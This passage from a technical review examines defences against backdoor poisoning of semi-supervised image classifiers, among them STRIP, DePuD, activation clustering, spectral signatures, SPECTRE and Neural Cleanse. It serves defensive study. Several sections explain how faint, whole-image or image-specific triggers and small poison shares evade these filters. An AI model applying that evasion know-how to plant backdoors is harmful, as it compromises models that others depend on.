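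STRIP fails completely only if the trigger often determines the model's prediction on the original image but not on the blends. This is plausible for a faint trigger, because a blend that gives both pictures equal weight halves the trigger's contrast. Suppose the model still gives "horse" a probability of 0.98 when the triggered frog from the example is blended with the ship. With the cat, it gives "horse" 0.60 and "cat" 0.40, and with the truck it gives "truck" 0.90 and "horse" 0.10. The average entropy is then 0.53, well above the boundary, so STRIP accepts an image that the model will classify as a horse.

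Another explanation is that some of these models have learned to give divided answers to blended images. This is an inference, and Shejwalkar and colleagues do not offer it for STRIP. MixMatch and ReMixMatch train on blended pairs of images, with labels blended in the same proportions. If a blend is half triggered horse and half ship, its training target is half "horse" and half "ship", which has an entropy of 1. The model therefore learns to divide its answer even when one of the images carries the trigger.

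An experiment by Gao and colleagues makes this more credible. They trained a model on blends of triggered and clean images with random labels, and the entropies of triggered inputs became similar to those of clean ones. The attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time, though the defender could notice that something was wrong because clean inputs now had entropies above 3. The comparison with MixMatch is loose, because the attacker chose the labels in that experiment, whereas MixMatch blends images as part of normal training. The entropy plots from Shejwalkar and colleagues also suggest this, since the range for SVHN is 0.5 to 2.5 with MixMatch but 0 to 1.5 with FixMatch.

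But FixMatch doesn't train on blended images, so blending cannot explain its failure on CIFAR-10. The two explanations also overlap, because blending could both weaken the backdoor and hide it from STRIP. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute ReMixMatch's lower attack success on CIFAR-10 partly to blending, which weakens the trigger during training.

Testing STRIP on the MixMatch model trained on CIFAR-10 would distinguish between the two explanations. The attack reached a 96.8% success rate there, so STRIP should work if its performance depends on the strength of the backdoor, but fail if training on blended images is what defeats it. Shejwalkar and colleagues report no STRIP result for that model. Their explanation is better supported than the alternative, but with only four results it is far from established.

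Feng and Li state that their attack also evades STRIP, but they put the evidence in a supplement, so this remains a claim. The published tests show that STRIP's premise can hold in a semi-supervised model but often doesn't. This is a problem for defenders, because an attacker loses little by settling for a backdoor that works 85% of the time.

### Telling labelled images from unlabelled ones

A filter of the unlabelled pool can exploit the fact that the attacker has tampered with only the unlabelled part of the training data, a division that supervised learning lacks. *Deep Neural Backdoor in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduces DePuD (short for detection and purification), which relies on this division.

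As Feng and Li describe it, the defender ignores the classes and assigns 0 to every labelled image and 1 to every unlabelled image. The defender then trains a model to tell the two groups apart, using heavy regularisation to discourage it from memorising individual images. Clean images of horses occur in both groups, so the model cannot tell which group they came from. The trigger occurs only in the unlabelled group, so the predictions for poisoned images should be extremely close to 1.

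The size of the labelled set matters here. If clean images look the same in both groups, the best prediction for any of them is the share of images that are unlabelled:

$$p_{\text{clean}} = \frac{n_u}{n_u + n_l}$$

where $n_u$ and $n_l$ are the numbers of unlabelled and labelled images. With 4,000 labels among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, this is 0.92, which leaves some room below 1. With 100 labels it is 0.998, and the poisoned images barely stand out. The defender can restore the gap by drawing equally from both groups during training, which brings the clean prediction down to 0.5, but the model then sees the same 100 labelled images over and over.

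Feng and Li found that DePuD picked out the visible patch of the label-consistent attack in the lower right corner of the image but could not detect their own faint patterns. The predictions for poisoned and clean unlabelled images almost completely overlapped.

A broader test gave a less tidy picture. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* ran DePuD against the whole-image trigger of Shejwalkar and colleagues on four datasets. In this version, as the supplement to *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* explains, DePuD finds the region of the image on which the model's attention rests and disturbs it with noise, so it repairs suspicious images instead of discarding them. The results for two of the datasets were:

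| Dataset | Algorithm | Labelled images | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 4,000 | 98.1% → 2.5% | 92.7% → 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ReMixMatch | 100 | 83.7% → 98.1% | 87.9% → 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | UDA | 100 | 98.1% → 87.7% | 92.8% → 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | FixMatch | 100 | 97.5% → 94.6% | 92.8% → 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | FlexMatch | 100 | 97.2% → 86.3% | 94.4% → 87.4% |
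| SVHN | MixMatch | 250 | 88.7% → 3.5% | 95.9% → 64.2% |
| SVHN | ReMixMatch | 250 | 50.0% → 7.6% | 92.2% → 87.9% |
| SVHN | UDA | 100 | 97.3% → 1.1% | 94.2% → 96.4% |
| SVHN | FixMatch | 100 | 98.8% → 0.6% | 97.6% → 96.9% |
| SVHN | FlexMatch | 100 | 98.8% → 11.2% | 93.9% → 92.4% |

DePuD also cut attack success to below 8% in all eight tests on STL-10 and CIFAR-100. It worked in 14 of 18 combinations, and clean accuracy stayed within ten points of its undefended level in 11 of those 14. All four failures were on CIFAR-10, where the attack became more effective with ReMixMatch.

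DePuD runs before the main training, so its detection step should depend little on which semi-supervised algorithm follows. Yet on CIFAR-10 it succeeded with MixMatch and failed with the other four algorithms. MixMatch was the only one with 4,000 labelled images instead of 100, which fits the calculation above. But the number of labels can't fully explain the results, because 100 were enough on SVHN.

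The same comparison included a trigger too faint to see. On CIFAR-10, DePuD reduced that attack's success rate from 91.2% to 1.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points. This doesn't necessarily contradict Feng and Li, who measured whether DePuD could detect the poisoned images, not what happened after the repair. The added noise may destroy a faint pattern even where detection is poor, and leave a stronger one intact. Feng and Li's patterns also differ from image to image, which probably makes them harder to learn than one fixed pattern. The visibility of a trigger does not reliably predict whether DePuD will stop it.

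### Searching the pool for blended images

Carlini proposed two filters against his own attack, in which a chain of blended images carries a false label from one picture to another. Both use only the pixels, without labels or a trained model.

The simpler method relies on every image in a chain being a mixture of the same two pictures. If each image is treated as a point whose coordinates are its pixel values, the whole chain lies on a straight line, which natural photographs almost never do. A search that samples images at random and checks whether three of them lie on a line found the poisoned images in less than ten minutes on one GPU.

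An attacker can avoid interpolating between two pictures in a straight line by using a generative network to morph one into the other. Carlini tried this with 1% poison, and it succeeded in nine of ten attempts.

His other filter detects images that are unusually close together. Agglomerative clustering starts with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two nearest clusters until the smallest remaining distance exceeds a threshold. Neighbours in a chain differ only slightly, so the chain ends up in one large cluster. Removing the largest cluster stopped the attack completely.

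A filter that looks for nearly identical images depends on its distance measure. Small shifts or colour changes make two such images look far apart in a pixel-by-pixel comparison, and Carlini expected that an attacker who made these changes would evade the filter. To avoid an endless contest over distance measures, he turned to a filter that tracks how predictions change during training.

Against a backdoor, pixel distance is of little use from the start. Take two different photographs of horses, $u$ and $v$, and add the same trigger $T$ to both. The distance between them is then

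$$\lVert (u+T) - (v+T) \rVert = \lVert u - v \rVert$$

The trigger cancels out when one poisoned image is subtracted from another, except where a pixel reaches its maximum or minimum value. A hundred poisoned images of horses are therefore as far apart as they were before poisoning, so they don't form a cluster, and they don't lie on a line either.

### Filters for other kinds of unlabelled training

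Recent defences designed for semi-supervised learning, such as the one in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, mostly alter the images rather than try to identify the poisoned ones. Newer filters come largely from related fields, especially self-supervised learning, in which a model learns a general representation of images without labels. One of these filters, PatchSearch, identifies and removes poisoned examples from self-supervised training data, according to *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026).

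*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) gave each example in a captioned image dataset an outlier score. Removing the most suspicious 10% and retraining from scratch did not significantly affect performance on clean data. For a patch trigger, removing 1% was enough. A defender with a large unlabelled pool could spare that much data, but the result may not transfer, because captions describe what a picture shows, much as labels do, and an unlabelled pool has no captions.

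At test time, *DEFUSE* (2026) replaces STRIP's blending with reconstruction. It uses a generative model to turn the suspect model's internal representation of an input back into an image, then checks whether the reconstruction matches the input in meaning. If the representation of a triggered frog resembles that of a horse, the reconstruction should show a horse and so reveal the trigger. The defender needs no knowledge of the training data or the attack, and can use publicly available generative models. Because DEFUSE does not depend on a trigger surviving blending, it is an attractive candidate for models trained with MixMatch. Its threat model covers self-supervised encoders trained on poisoned unlabelled data, but not classifiers that learn from their own pseudo-labels.

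## Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two defences from 2018, train a network on the suspect data and compare its internal representations of the images. They don't rely on pixel comparisons such as Carlini's, which reveal little about a backdoor.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both group images by label before looking for anomalies. Researchers who study poisoned unlabelled data have mostly dismissed them for this reason, although the missing labels are the easier problem to work around.

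### Splitting each class in two

When a network processes an image, each layer outputs a list of numbers, called activations. Those of the last hidden layer describe the image just before the network picks a class. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a poisoned network reaches the same answer for different reasons. It classifies a real horse as a horse because of the mane and legs, but a stamped frog as a horse because of frog features and the trigger. The activations should therefore differ. Their method has four steps:

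1. Train a network on the untrusted data, run every training image through it and record the last hidden layer's activations.
2. Group the images by label.
3. Reduce the activations to ten numbers per image with independent component analysis, which looks for combinations of activations that vary independently of one another.
4. Split each group in two with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, and moves the centres until the assignments settle.

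K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues offer three tests:

- **Exclusionary reclassification** trains a new model without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the removed images. Let $l$ be the number that the new model assigns to their original label, and $p$ the number that it assigns to the most common other class. The cluster counts as poison if $l/p$ is below a threshold, by default 1.
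- **Relative size** relies on clean classes splitting fairly evenly. A cluster smaller than the largest share the attacker could plausibly have poisoned is suspicious.
- **The silhouette score** measures how well two clusters fit the data. If the fit is good, the smaller cluster is probably poison.

The tests of activation clustering used dirty-label poison. On MNIST, with 10% of each class poisoned, the method separated poisoned from clean digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no errors on a set of traffic signs or on film reviews. Its accuracy also stayed above 99.8% when the digits 7, 8 and 9 were merged into one class to test whether natural variety would reduce it.

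Poisoned classes usually split into a cluster of poisoned images and a cluster of clean ones, while clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30. The silhouette score was less reliable, because clean classes scored up to 0.11 and two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09. Chen and colleagues concluded that exclusionary reclassification was the best of the three tests.

### Scoring images along one direction

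Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also group the images by label, but they give each image a score instead of splitting the group. Let $R(x_i)$ be the network's representation of image $x_i$, a list of activations from one of the later layers, and let $\hat{R}$ be the average representation of the $n$ images with that label. The defender subtracts $\hat{R}$ from each representation, stacks the results as the rows of a matrix, and computes its top right singular vector $v$. This is the direction in which the representations vary most. The outlier score of an image is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

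$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Suppose representations had only two numbers and $v$ were $(0.6, 0.8)$. An image that differs from the average by $(3, 4)$ would score $5^2 = 25$, while one that differs by $(1, -1)$ would score 0.04. A defender who expects at most $\varepsilon$ poisoned images in a class removes the $1.5\varepsilon$ highest-scoring images from every class and retrains from scratch.

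Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with small triggers on mislabelled images. The table below gives their main results with 250 poisoned images, ordered by backdoor strength. The last column shows how often a network trained on clean data assigns the same triggered images to the target class.

| Target class | Attack success before removal | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Clean network |
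|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bird | 97.9% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cat | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| Deer | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Retraining removed the backdoor in all eight cases, and clean accuracy stayed between 92.2% and 93.0%. When 500 images were poisoned, the method never left more than seven of them in the training data. It missed more poisoned images when the backdoor was weaker, but the 57 left were too few to plant this kind of backdoor again. They might be enough in semi-supervised learning, where Shejwalkar and colleagues needed only about 50 images to reach 81.5% attack success against UDA.

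### Can pseudo-labels replace the labels?

Connor and Emanuele rule out activation clustering and spectral signatures because both methods use training labels to find clusters, and unlabelled data have no labels. Feng and Li list activation clustering among the defences their attack bypasses, but they ran no experiment to test this. They argue, much as Connor and Emanuele do, that a defender cannot sort unlabelled images by label, so the attack "can naturally bypass" the method.

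A trained semi-supervised model can predict a class for every unlabelled image, and the defender can group the images by those predictions. Chen and colleagues describe activation clustering as grouping images by label, but their pseudocode groups them by the class that the trained network predicts. The two groupings nearly coincide in a supervised network, because it has learned to reproduce its training labels. The pseudocode version also runs on unlabelled data without any change. Spectral signatures would need a small change, because the published algorithm loops over the training labels. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) still describes it that way.

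This substitution works only if the poisoned images end up in the same group, which they do in a successful attack. Connor and Emanuele tracked the pseudo-labels of poisoned images during FixMatch training. When the images were weakly or moderately altered, the model ended up confidently predicting the target class for nearly all of them, including some it had earlier confidently assigned to other classes. Feng and Li also say that the model classifies all their poisoned images as the target class, which weakens their argument that a defender could not group them.

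An attacker can't easily avoid this by scattering the poison across the groups, because that would also weaken the backdoor. But the defender has to use predictions from late in training, since earlier ones would scatter the poison.

Pseudo-labels cause a different problem because some of them are wrong. The FixMatch model that Shejwalkar and colleagues poisoned had a clean accuracy of 93.5% on CIFAR-10. If it is about as accurate on its unlabelled training images, a group of 5,000 predicted horses contains roughly 325 images of other animals and vehicles, compared with 100 poisoned images. Activation clustering is designed to find images whose content conflicts with their label, such as a deer in the horse group. K-means might therefore isolate these mistakes instead of the poison, and exclusionary reclassification would then wrongly mark them as poison, since a new model may well classify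 them correctly. False alarms would be even more common for classes that the model often confuses, such as cats and birds.

Pseudo-labels would be more useful against dirty-label poison, if such an attack worked. If the model had learned to classify frogs stamped with the trigger as horses, grouping images by predicted class would put these frogs among the real horses, where they should stand out much as they do in supervised learning.

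### When the poison belongs to its class

Chen and colleagues suggest that their method works because poisoned images largely resemble the class they came from. A network with a backdoor can still distinguish frogs from horses, so its activations for frogs stamped with the trigger stay close to those for ordinary frogs. On MNIST, they found that poisoned digits clustered near clean digits of their original classes. Tran and colleagues argue that because the trigger changes an image's label, it is a strong signal for classification, and the network learns to amplify it.

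If the attacker stamps the trigger on horses, the source and target classes are the same, so the poisoned horses differ from the clean ones only in having the trigger. There is some reason to expect this difference to be visible, because a network with a working backdoor must respond to the trigger somehow. This response has to move a stamped frog's representation towards "horse", but it may only make a stamped horse's representation more typical of its class. Clean horses already vary in how typical they are, so the poisoned ones could fall within the normal range.

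Exclusionary reclassification fails here even if the clustering is perfect. Suppose k-means puts all 100 stamped horses in one cluster. The defender removes them and trains a new model without the trigger in its training data. The stamped images are horses with a faint pattern over them, so the new model classifies most of them as horses. The ratio $l/p$ is therefore far above 1, and the cluster passes the test as clean. Chen and colleagues also propose a faster repair, which relabels the poison with its source class and continues training. This would also be useless, because the source class is "horse". A test based on cluster size could still catch the poison, since a clean class would rarely split 98/2.

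*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures against its own clean-label attack in supervised learning. In each test, 100 of the 800 images in the target class were poisoned, and the defender knew which class to search. The method flagged 135 images per test. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned, and in the best case the method found almost half of the poison. The paper attributes this to the small separation between poisoned and clean images in the network's representation. One in eight images was poisoned, so a shortage of poison is unlikely to be the main reason for the poor detection. However, this attack keeps the trigger hidden in the training images, whereas the attacks on unlabelled data add it openly, so the result may understate how well spectral signatures would detect them.

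*Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) tested triggers that alter an image's frequencies, the repeating light and dark waves that make it up, instead of stamping a patch on it. With 0.4% of the training data poisoned, spectral signatures failed to separate poisoned from clean images on three network architectures. Activation clustering also failed, splitting the poisoned class into two clusters of similar size. These results matter for semi-supervised learning because *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* found that a frequency trigger was one of the two most successful there. But the failure may not be due to the type of trigger, because the poisoned share was also small.

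### One hundred images among five thousand

The attack by Shejwalkar and colleagues poisons 100 CIFAR-10 images from a class of about 5,000, or 2%. Chen and colleagues tested their defence only on poisoned shares between 10% and 33%, and on traffic signs they could not plant a backdoor with 10% or less.

A rough calculation shows why a small share is hard for k-means. The algorithm looks for the split that most reduces the squared distances between images and their cluster's centre. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the $n$ images is poisoned, that the average poisoned and clean images are a distance $\Delta$ apart, and that the clean images follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in their widest direction. Isolating the poison reduces the total by $n\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$, while cutting the clean images down the middle reduces it by about $0.64\,n\sigma^2$.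 K-means therefore prefers to isolate the poison only if

$$\Delta > \sigma\sqrt{\frac{0.64}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}$$

This requires a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations at 10% poison, but 5.7 at 2%. The calculation ignores the compression step, so the exact figures matter less than the trend.

Tran and colleagues prove a similar result for spectral signatures. If the variance of the clean and poisoned representations is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and their means $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ satisfy

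$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

then the top direction separates nearly all of the poison from nearly all of the clean images. The required gap is 7.7$\sigma$ at 10% poison and 17.3$\sigma$ at 2%. This condition guarantees success but is not necessary for it, so the method can work with a smaller gap.

Removing clean images by mistake does little harm, because with $\varepsilon = 100$ images the defender removes only 150 from each of the ten classes, or 3% of the training set. Missing poisoned images is the greater danger. If the scores were no better than chance, the removed images would include only about three of the 100 poisoned ones, and the attack would be almost unaffected.

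In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested when the original spectral signatures method fails. They used a single-pixel trigger on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, whose labels still conflict with their content. The method removed the backdoor completely with at least 512 poisoned images, but failed with between about 64 and 256. In that range it even made the attack more successful, because it removed clean images and left poisoned ones. The semi-supervised attack's 100 poisoned images fall within this range.

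These results may also explain a disagreement in the literature. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as an example of poison that doesn't separate well from clean images, although Tran and colleagues had removed small triggers of this kind. The survey may be describing cases with less poison.

Training also takes longer in semi-supervised learning. Both methods need two training runs, and exclusionary reclassification needs at least one more. On the hardware that Shejwalkar and colleagues used, 200,000 training steps on CIFAR-10 took about 15 minutes for supervised learning and 28 hours for FixMatch.

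### SPECTRE and small amounts of poison

Hayase and colleagues traced the failure to the direction spectral signatures uses, which is the one in which the images of a class vary most. When there is little poison, this direction mainly reflects differences among clean images. The poison often stands out in a different direction, in which clean images barely vary, so the method misses it.

SPECTRE, their replacement, first compresses the representations to a smaller number of dimensions. It then estimates the mean $\hat{\mu}$ and covariance $\hat{\Sigma}$ of the clean images with robust statistics, which a small share of bad data can't distort much. With these estimates it whitens each representation $h_i$:

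$$\tilde{h}_i = \hat{\Sigma}^{-1/2}(h_i - \hat{\mu})$$

Whitening rescales the data so that clean images vary equally in every direction. Any direction with extra variation then probably reflects poison. Finally, SPECTRE gives each image the score

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde{h}_i^{\top} Q\, \tilde{h}_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\left(\frac{4(\tilde{\Sigma} - I)}{\lVert\tilde{\Sigma}\rVert_2 - 1}\right)$$

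where $\tilde{\Sigma}$ is the covariance of all the whitened images, poison included, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $Q$ gives more weight to directions with extra variation, but it doesn't rely on a single one. As before, the defender removes 1.5 times as many images as they expect to be poisoned.

SPECTRE removed the single-pixel backdoor at every amount of poison tested, including amounts at which spectral signatures failed. It also removed most of the poisoned images when they were split among several triggers, missing 30 of 250 with two triggers and five of 62 with three. A poison share of 2% is therefore not in itself too small to detect, at least when the images are mislabelled.

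Hayase and colleagues include a clean-label attack in their tests and report that SPECTRE eliminates backdoors under a broad range of attacks. But every image in those tests had a label. They also describe clean-label attacks as using images that blend the target class with another class, so the poisoned images may still differ somewhat in content from clean ones. A defence has less to detect in an ordinary horse image with a whole-image trigger.

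The trusted labelled set in semi-supervised learning may give the defender an advantage that Hayase and colleagues did not assume. The defender could estimate the clean mean and covariance from the labelled images instead of relying on robust statistics. FixMatch's ten labelled images per class are far too few for this, because ten points can show variation in at most nine directions. The 400 per class used for MixMatch might be enough, although the model has already trained on them and may represent them differently from unlabelled images.

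### The missing experiment

*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* makes the strongest published claim about these methods in semi-supervised learning. It states that the pattern behind activation clustering no longer exists in attacked semi-supervised models. The claim is one sentence in a review of related work, with no plot, detection rate or experiment to support it, and activation clustering is not among the four existing defences that the paper tested. The claim may well be right, since clean-label poison removes the contrast that the method relies on. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested five defences against their attack, but did not include activation clustering or spectral signatures.

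Nobody appears to have published a full test of activation clustering, spectral signatures or SPECTRE on pseudo-labels. A defender could run one with existing methods: train FixMatch on a poisoned pool, group the images by the model's final predictions, run each filter and retrain. The results would need to include the number of poisoned images removed, as well as the attack success rate and clean accuracy after retraining. Repeating the test with the true labels in place of the predictions would show how much of any failure comes from wrong pseudo-labels and how much from poison that resembles its class.

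## Reconstructing the trigger with Neural Cleanse

A defender can also test the trained model rather than the training data, by measuring how much an image has to change before the model classifies it as a horse. If the model has a backdoor for "horse", a very small change should be enough, because the trigger is itself a very small change. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to find the target class and reconstruct a trigger for it, then trains the model to ignore that trigger.

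### Searching for the smallest mask

Neural Cleanse describes a trigger by a pattern $\Delta$, which is a full-size colour image, and a mask $m$, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. Adding the trigger to an image $x$ produces

$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \Delta$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel as it was, 1 replaces it with the pattern, and values in between blend the two.

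For each class $y_t$, the defender takes a set $X$ of clean images and solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss of the model $f$ on the altered images, with $y_t$ as the correct label. The second is the sum of the mask values, so it penalises large triggers. Wang and colleagues adjusted the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that adding the trigger still made $f$ classify more than 99% of the clean images as $y_t$.

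A model with ten classes yields ten masks. For a clean class, the mask has to change enough of each image to make the model classify frogs, ships and trucks all as that class. For the target class, the attacker's trigger already does this, so the smallest mask should be no larger than the trigger.

### The anomaly index

To decide whether a mask is suspiciously small, Neural Cleanse compares it with the others. If $s_i$ is the size of the mask for class $i$ and $\tilde{s}$ is the median size, the anomaly index is

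$$a_i = \frac{|s_i - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \cdot \operatorname{median}_j |s_j - \tilde{s}|}$$

The denominator contains the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. The constant 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. The defender flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median mask size.

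Suppose the search on a CIFAR-10 model gives these (made-up) sizes:

| | Plane | Car | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 62 | 70 | 55 | 48 | 58 | 52 | 66 | 14 | 74 | 68 |
| Distance from median | 2 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 46 | 14 | 8 |

The median size is 60 and the median distance is 8, so the denominator is about 11.9. "Horse" has an index of 3.9, so the defender flags it. The next highest index is 1.2, for "ship". If the horse mask had a size of 40, it would still be the smallest of the ten, but its index would be only 1.7 and the model would pass as clean. In this example, the defender flags only masks smaller than about 36.

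### Repairing the model

The defender then uses the reconstructed trigger to remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues took a clean sample of 10% of the training data, added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of it, kept the correct labels, and trained the model for one more epoch. A frog with the trigger is still labelled "frog", so the model learns that the pattern does not indicate a horse.

They tested this on six supervised models. Four had learned a backdoor from dirty-label poison, with a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two were face-recognition models into which another group had inserted a backdoor without the original training data, using triggers designed to excite particular neurons. The last column shows what happened when the extra training used clean images only:

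| Model | Mask size, true → reconstructed | Attack success before | After repair | After clean training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 → 12 | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 16 → 15 | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| YouTube faces | 25 → 23 | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Public figures' faces | 576 → 171 | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| Inserted backdoor, square | 3,481 → 311 | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
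| Inserted backdoor, watermark | 3,598 → 574 | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. The method also wrongly flagged some clean classes, including 23 of the 1,283 people in the YouTube model. Repairing these as well reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The largest drop in clean accuracy from any repair was 3.6 percentage points, on traffic signs.

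In the four poisoned models, clean training alone removed almost none of the backdoor, so the reconstructed trigger was essential. In the other two, clean training removed most or all of it, so they are weak evidence on whether a poor reconstruction is good enough. Another test suggests that it may not be. Wang and colleagues also removed the neurons that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. In the inserted-backdoor model with the square, this cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. The two triggers largely activated different neurons.

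### Running it after semi-supervised training

Neural Cleanse can detect backdoors without training labels. Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has correctly labelled images, but the loss compares the model's prediction only with the class under test. The defender would use true labels only to exclude images that already belong to that class, and could use the model's own predictions instead.

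A semi-supervised defender could therefore run the search on the unlabelled pool instead of a trusted labelled set of 100 images. If the attacker poisoned 100 of 50,000 images, 99.8% of the data is clean, and the poisoned horses would hardly affect a search for changes that turn other animals into horses. With only 100 images, the search might find changes that work on those images and no others, because it has to set 1,024 mask values and 3,072 colour values for a CIFAR-10 image. In the smallest test by Wang and colleagues, about 325 face images were enough to detect the backdoor.

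The search should also take far less time than training. It took 14.6 seconds per class on the YouTube model, so ten classes should take minutes.

The repair needs correct labels, which would mean 5,000 labels for 10% of CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues found that the amount of data generally made little difference, so a smaller labelled set might be enough. The defender could also label each image with the model's prediction before adding the reconstructed trigger. If the model is accurate, most of these labels would be right.

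A weaker backdoor could hinder Neural Cleanse more than the missing labels. All six backdoors in the original tests had success rates of at least 97%, whereas many backdoors in semi-supervised models are weaker. If the attacker's trigger changes the prediction for only 88% of images, it falls short of the search's 99% requirement. The search then has to enlarge or strengthen the mask to convert more images, which makes the target class look more like the others. Wang and colleagues report that detection was not sensitive to the exact requirement, so a defender could lower it to 80%, for example.

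### How large a trigger can be

Neural Cleanse also relies on the trigger being small. To find the limit, Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on the traffic sign images, which are 32 by 32 pixels, the same size as CIFAR-10 images. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, its mask no longer stood out from those of the clean classes. The limit was 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for YouTube faces. They attribute the difference to the clean classes' masks, which tend to be larger when a model has more classes. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so its limit may be closer to the 18% for digits.

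A whole-image trigger can stay within the limit because the penalty $|m|$ depends on the strength of the mask as well as its area. For example, a mask value of 0.1 at each of the 1,024 pixels can reproduce a faint pattern that makes some pixels brighter than others by a tenth of the full range. The mask values add up to about 102, roughly the same as for a solid square of 10 by 10 pixels.

Finding such a mask may be the harder part. The search has to reproduce a weak signal accurately across the entire image, but the penalty pushes most mask values towards zero, which favours compact patches. The search may end with a patch that works by resembling a horse instead of activating the backdoor, and its mask would be about as large as those for the clean classes.

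Semi-supervised training could make the search easier in one respect. Strong augmentation crops and covers the poisoned images, so a model that still learns the trigger has probably learned to respond to parts of it. The smallest effective mask might then contain only a fragment of the pattern. But repairing the model against one fragment might leave it vulnerable to the rest. Wang and colleagues faced a similar problem when they planted nine square triggers in different positions, all for the same target class. One round of detection and repair neutralised only one square, but three rounds brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

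### Tests against image-wide triggers

In supervised learning, triggers that spread across the image can evade Neural Cleanse. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) uses a trigger that affects the whole image and varies from one image to the next. The anomaly index stayed below 2 and was similar for clean and backdoored models. The complexity of the pattern alone does not explain this, since *Neural Cleanse* reports success against small checkerboard-shaped triggers and squares of random colours.

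*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that Neural Cleanse works against patches but can miss triggers that blend a pattern into the image or warp it. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) likewise calls blended triggers substantially harder to detect and remove than local patches, because they leave only subtle traces and often resemble natural variation.

The evidence for semi-supervised learning comes from Feng and Li, who ran Neural Cleanse on models poisoned with their own image-specific patterns. They assumed that the defender had enough labelled images for the search, which favours the defence, but every class still had an anomaly index below 2. They show these values only in a plot in an appendix. In their STRIP test, which is in the same appendix, the entropies of 500 clean and 500 triggered images almost coincided.

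Feng and Li suggest that Neural Cleanse fails because it relies on the classification layers, whereas their attack affects the entire network. This explanation is not very convincing, since the search for a mask also works through the entire network, from the prediction back to the pixels. A simpler explanation is that Neural Cleanse looks for one fixed pattern, while their attack uses a different pattern for each image. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off* gives the same reason for its own result in supervised learning, where every training image has a label. The trigger alone can therefore defeat Neural Cleanse.

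The test also covers only detection. A defender who doubts the threshold could reconstruct a trigger for each of the ten classes and repair the model against all of them. Wang and colleagues did this with a traffic-sign model that had a backdoor for each of its 43 classes, and the average attack success rate fell to 2.8%. Feng and Li do not report how this repair would affect their backdoor. It might do little, because one fixed trigger may be a poor substitute for patterns that vary.

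Connor and Emanuele used a trigger with a patch in each corner of the image. They expect reconstruction methods to identify it more easily than a less conspicuous trigger, but they did not test this. Their expectation fits the results for white squares, since four small patches still need only a small mask. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test Neural Cleanse, so there is no result for their fixed whole-image trigger either. That trigger is an intermediate case, because it covers the whole image but is the same every time.

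### Methods that drop the small mask

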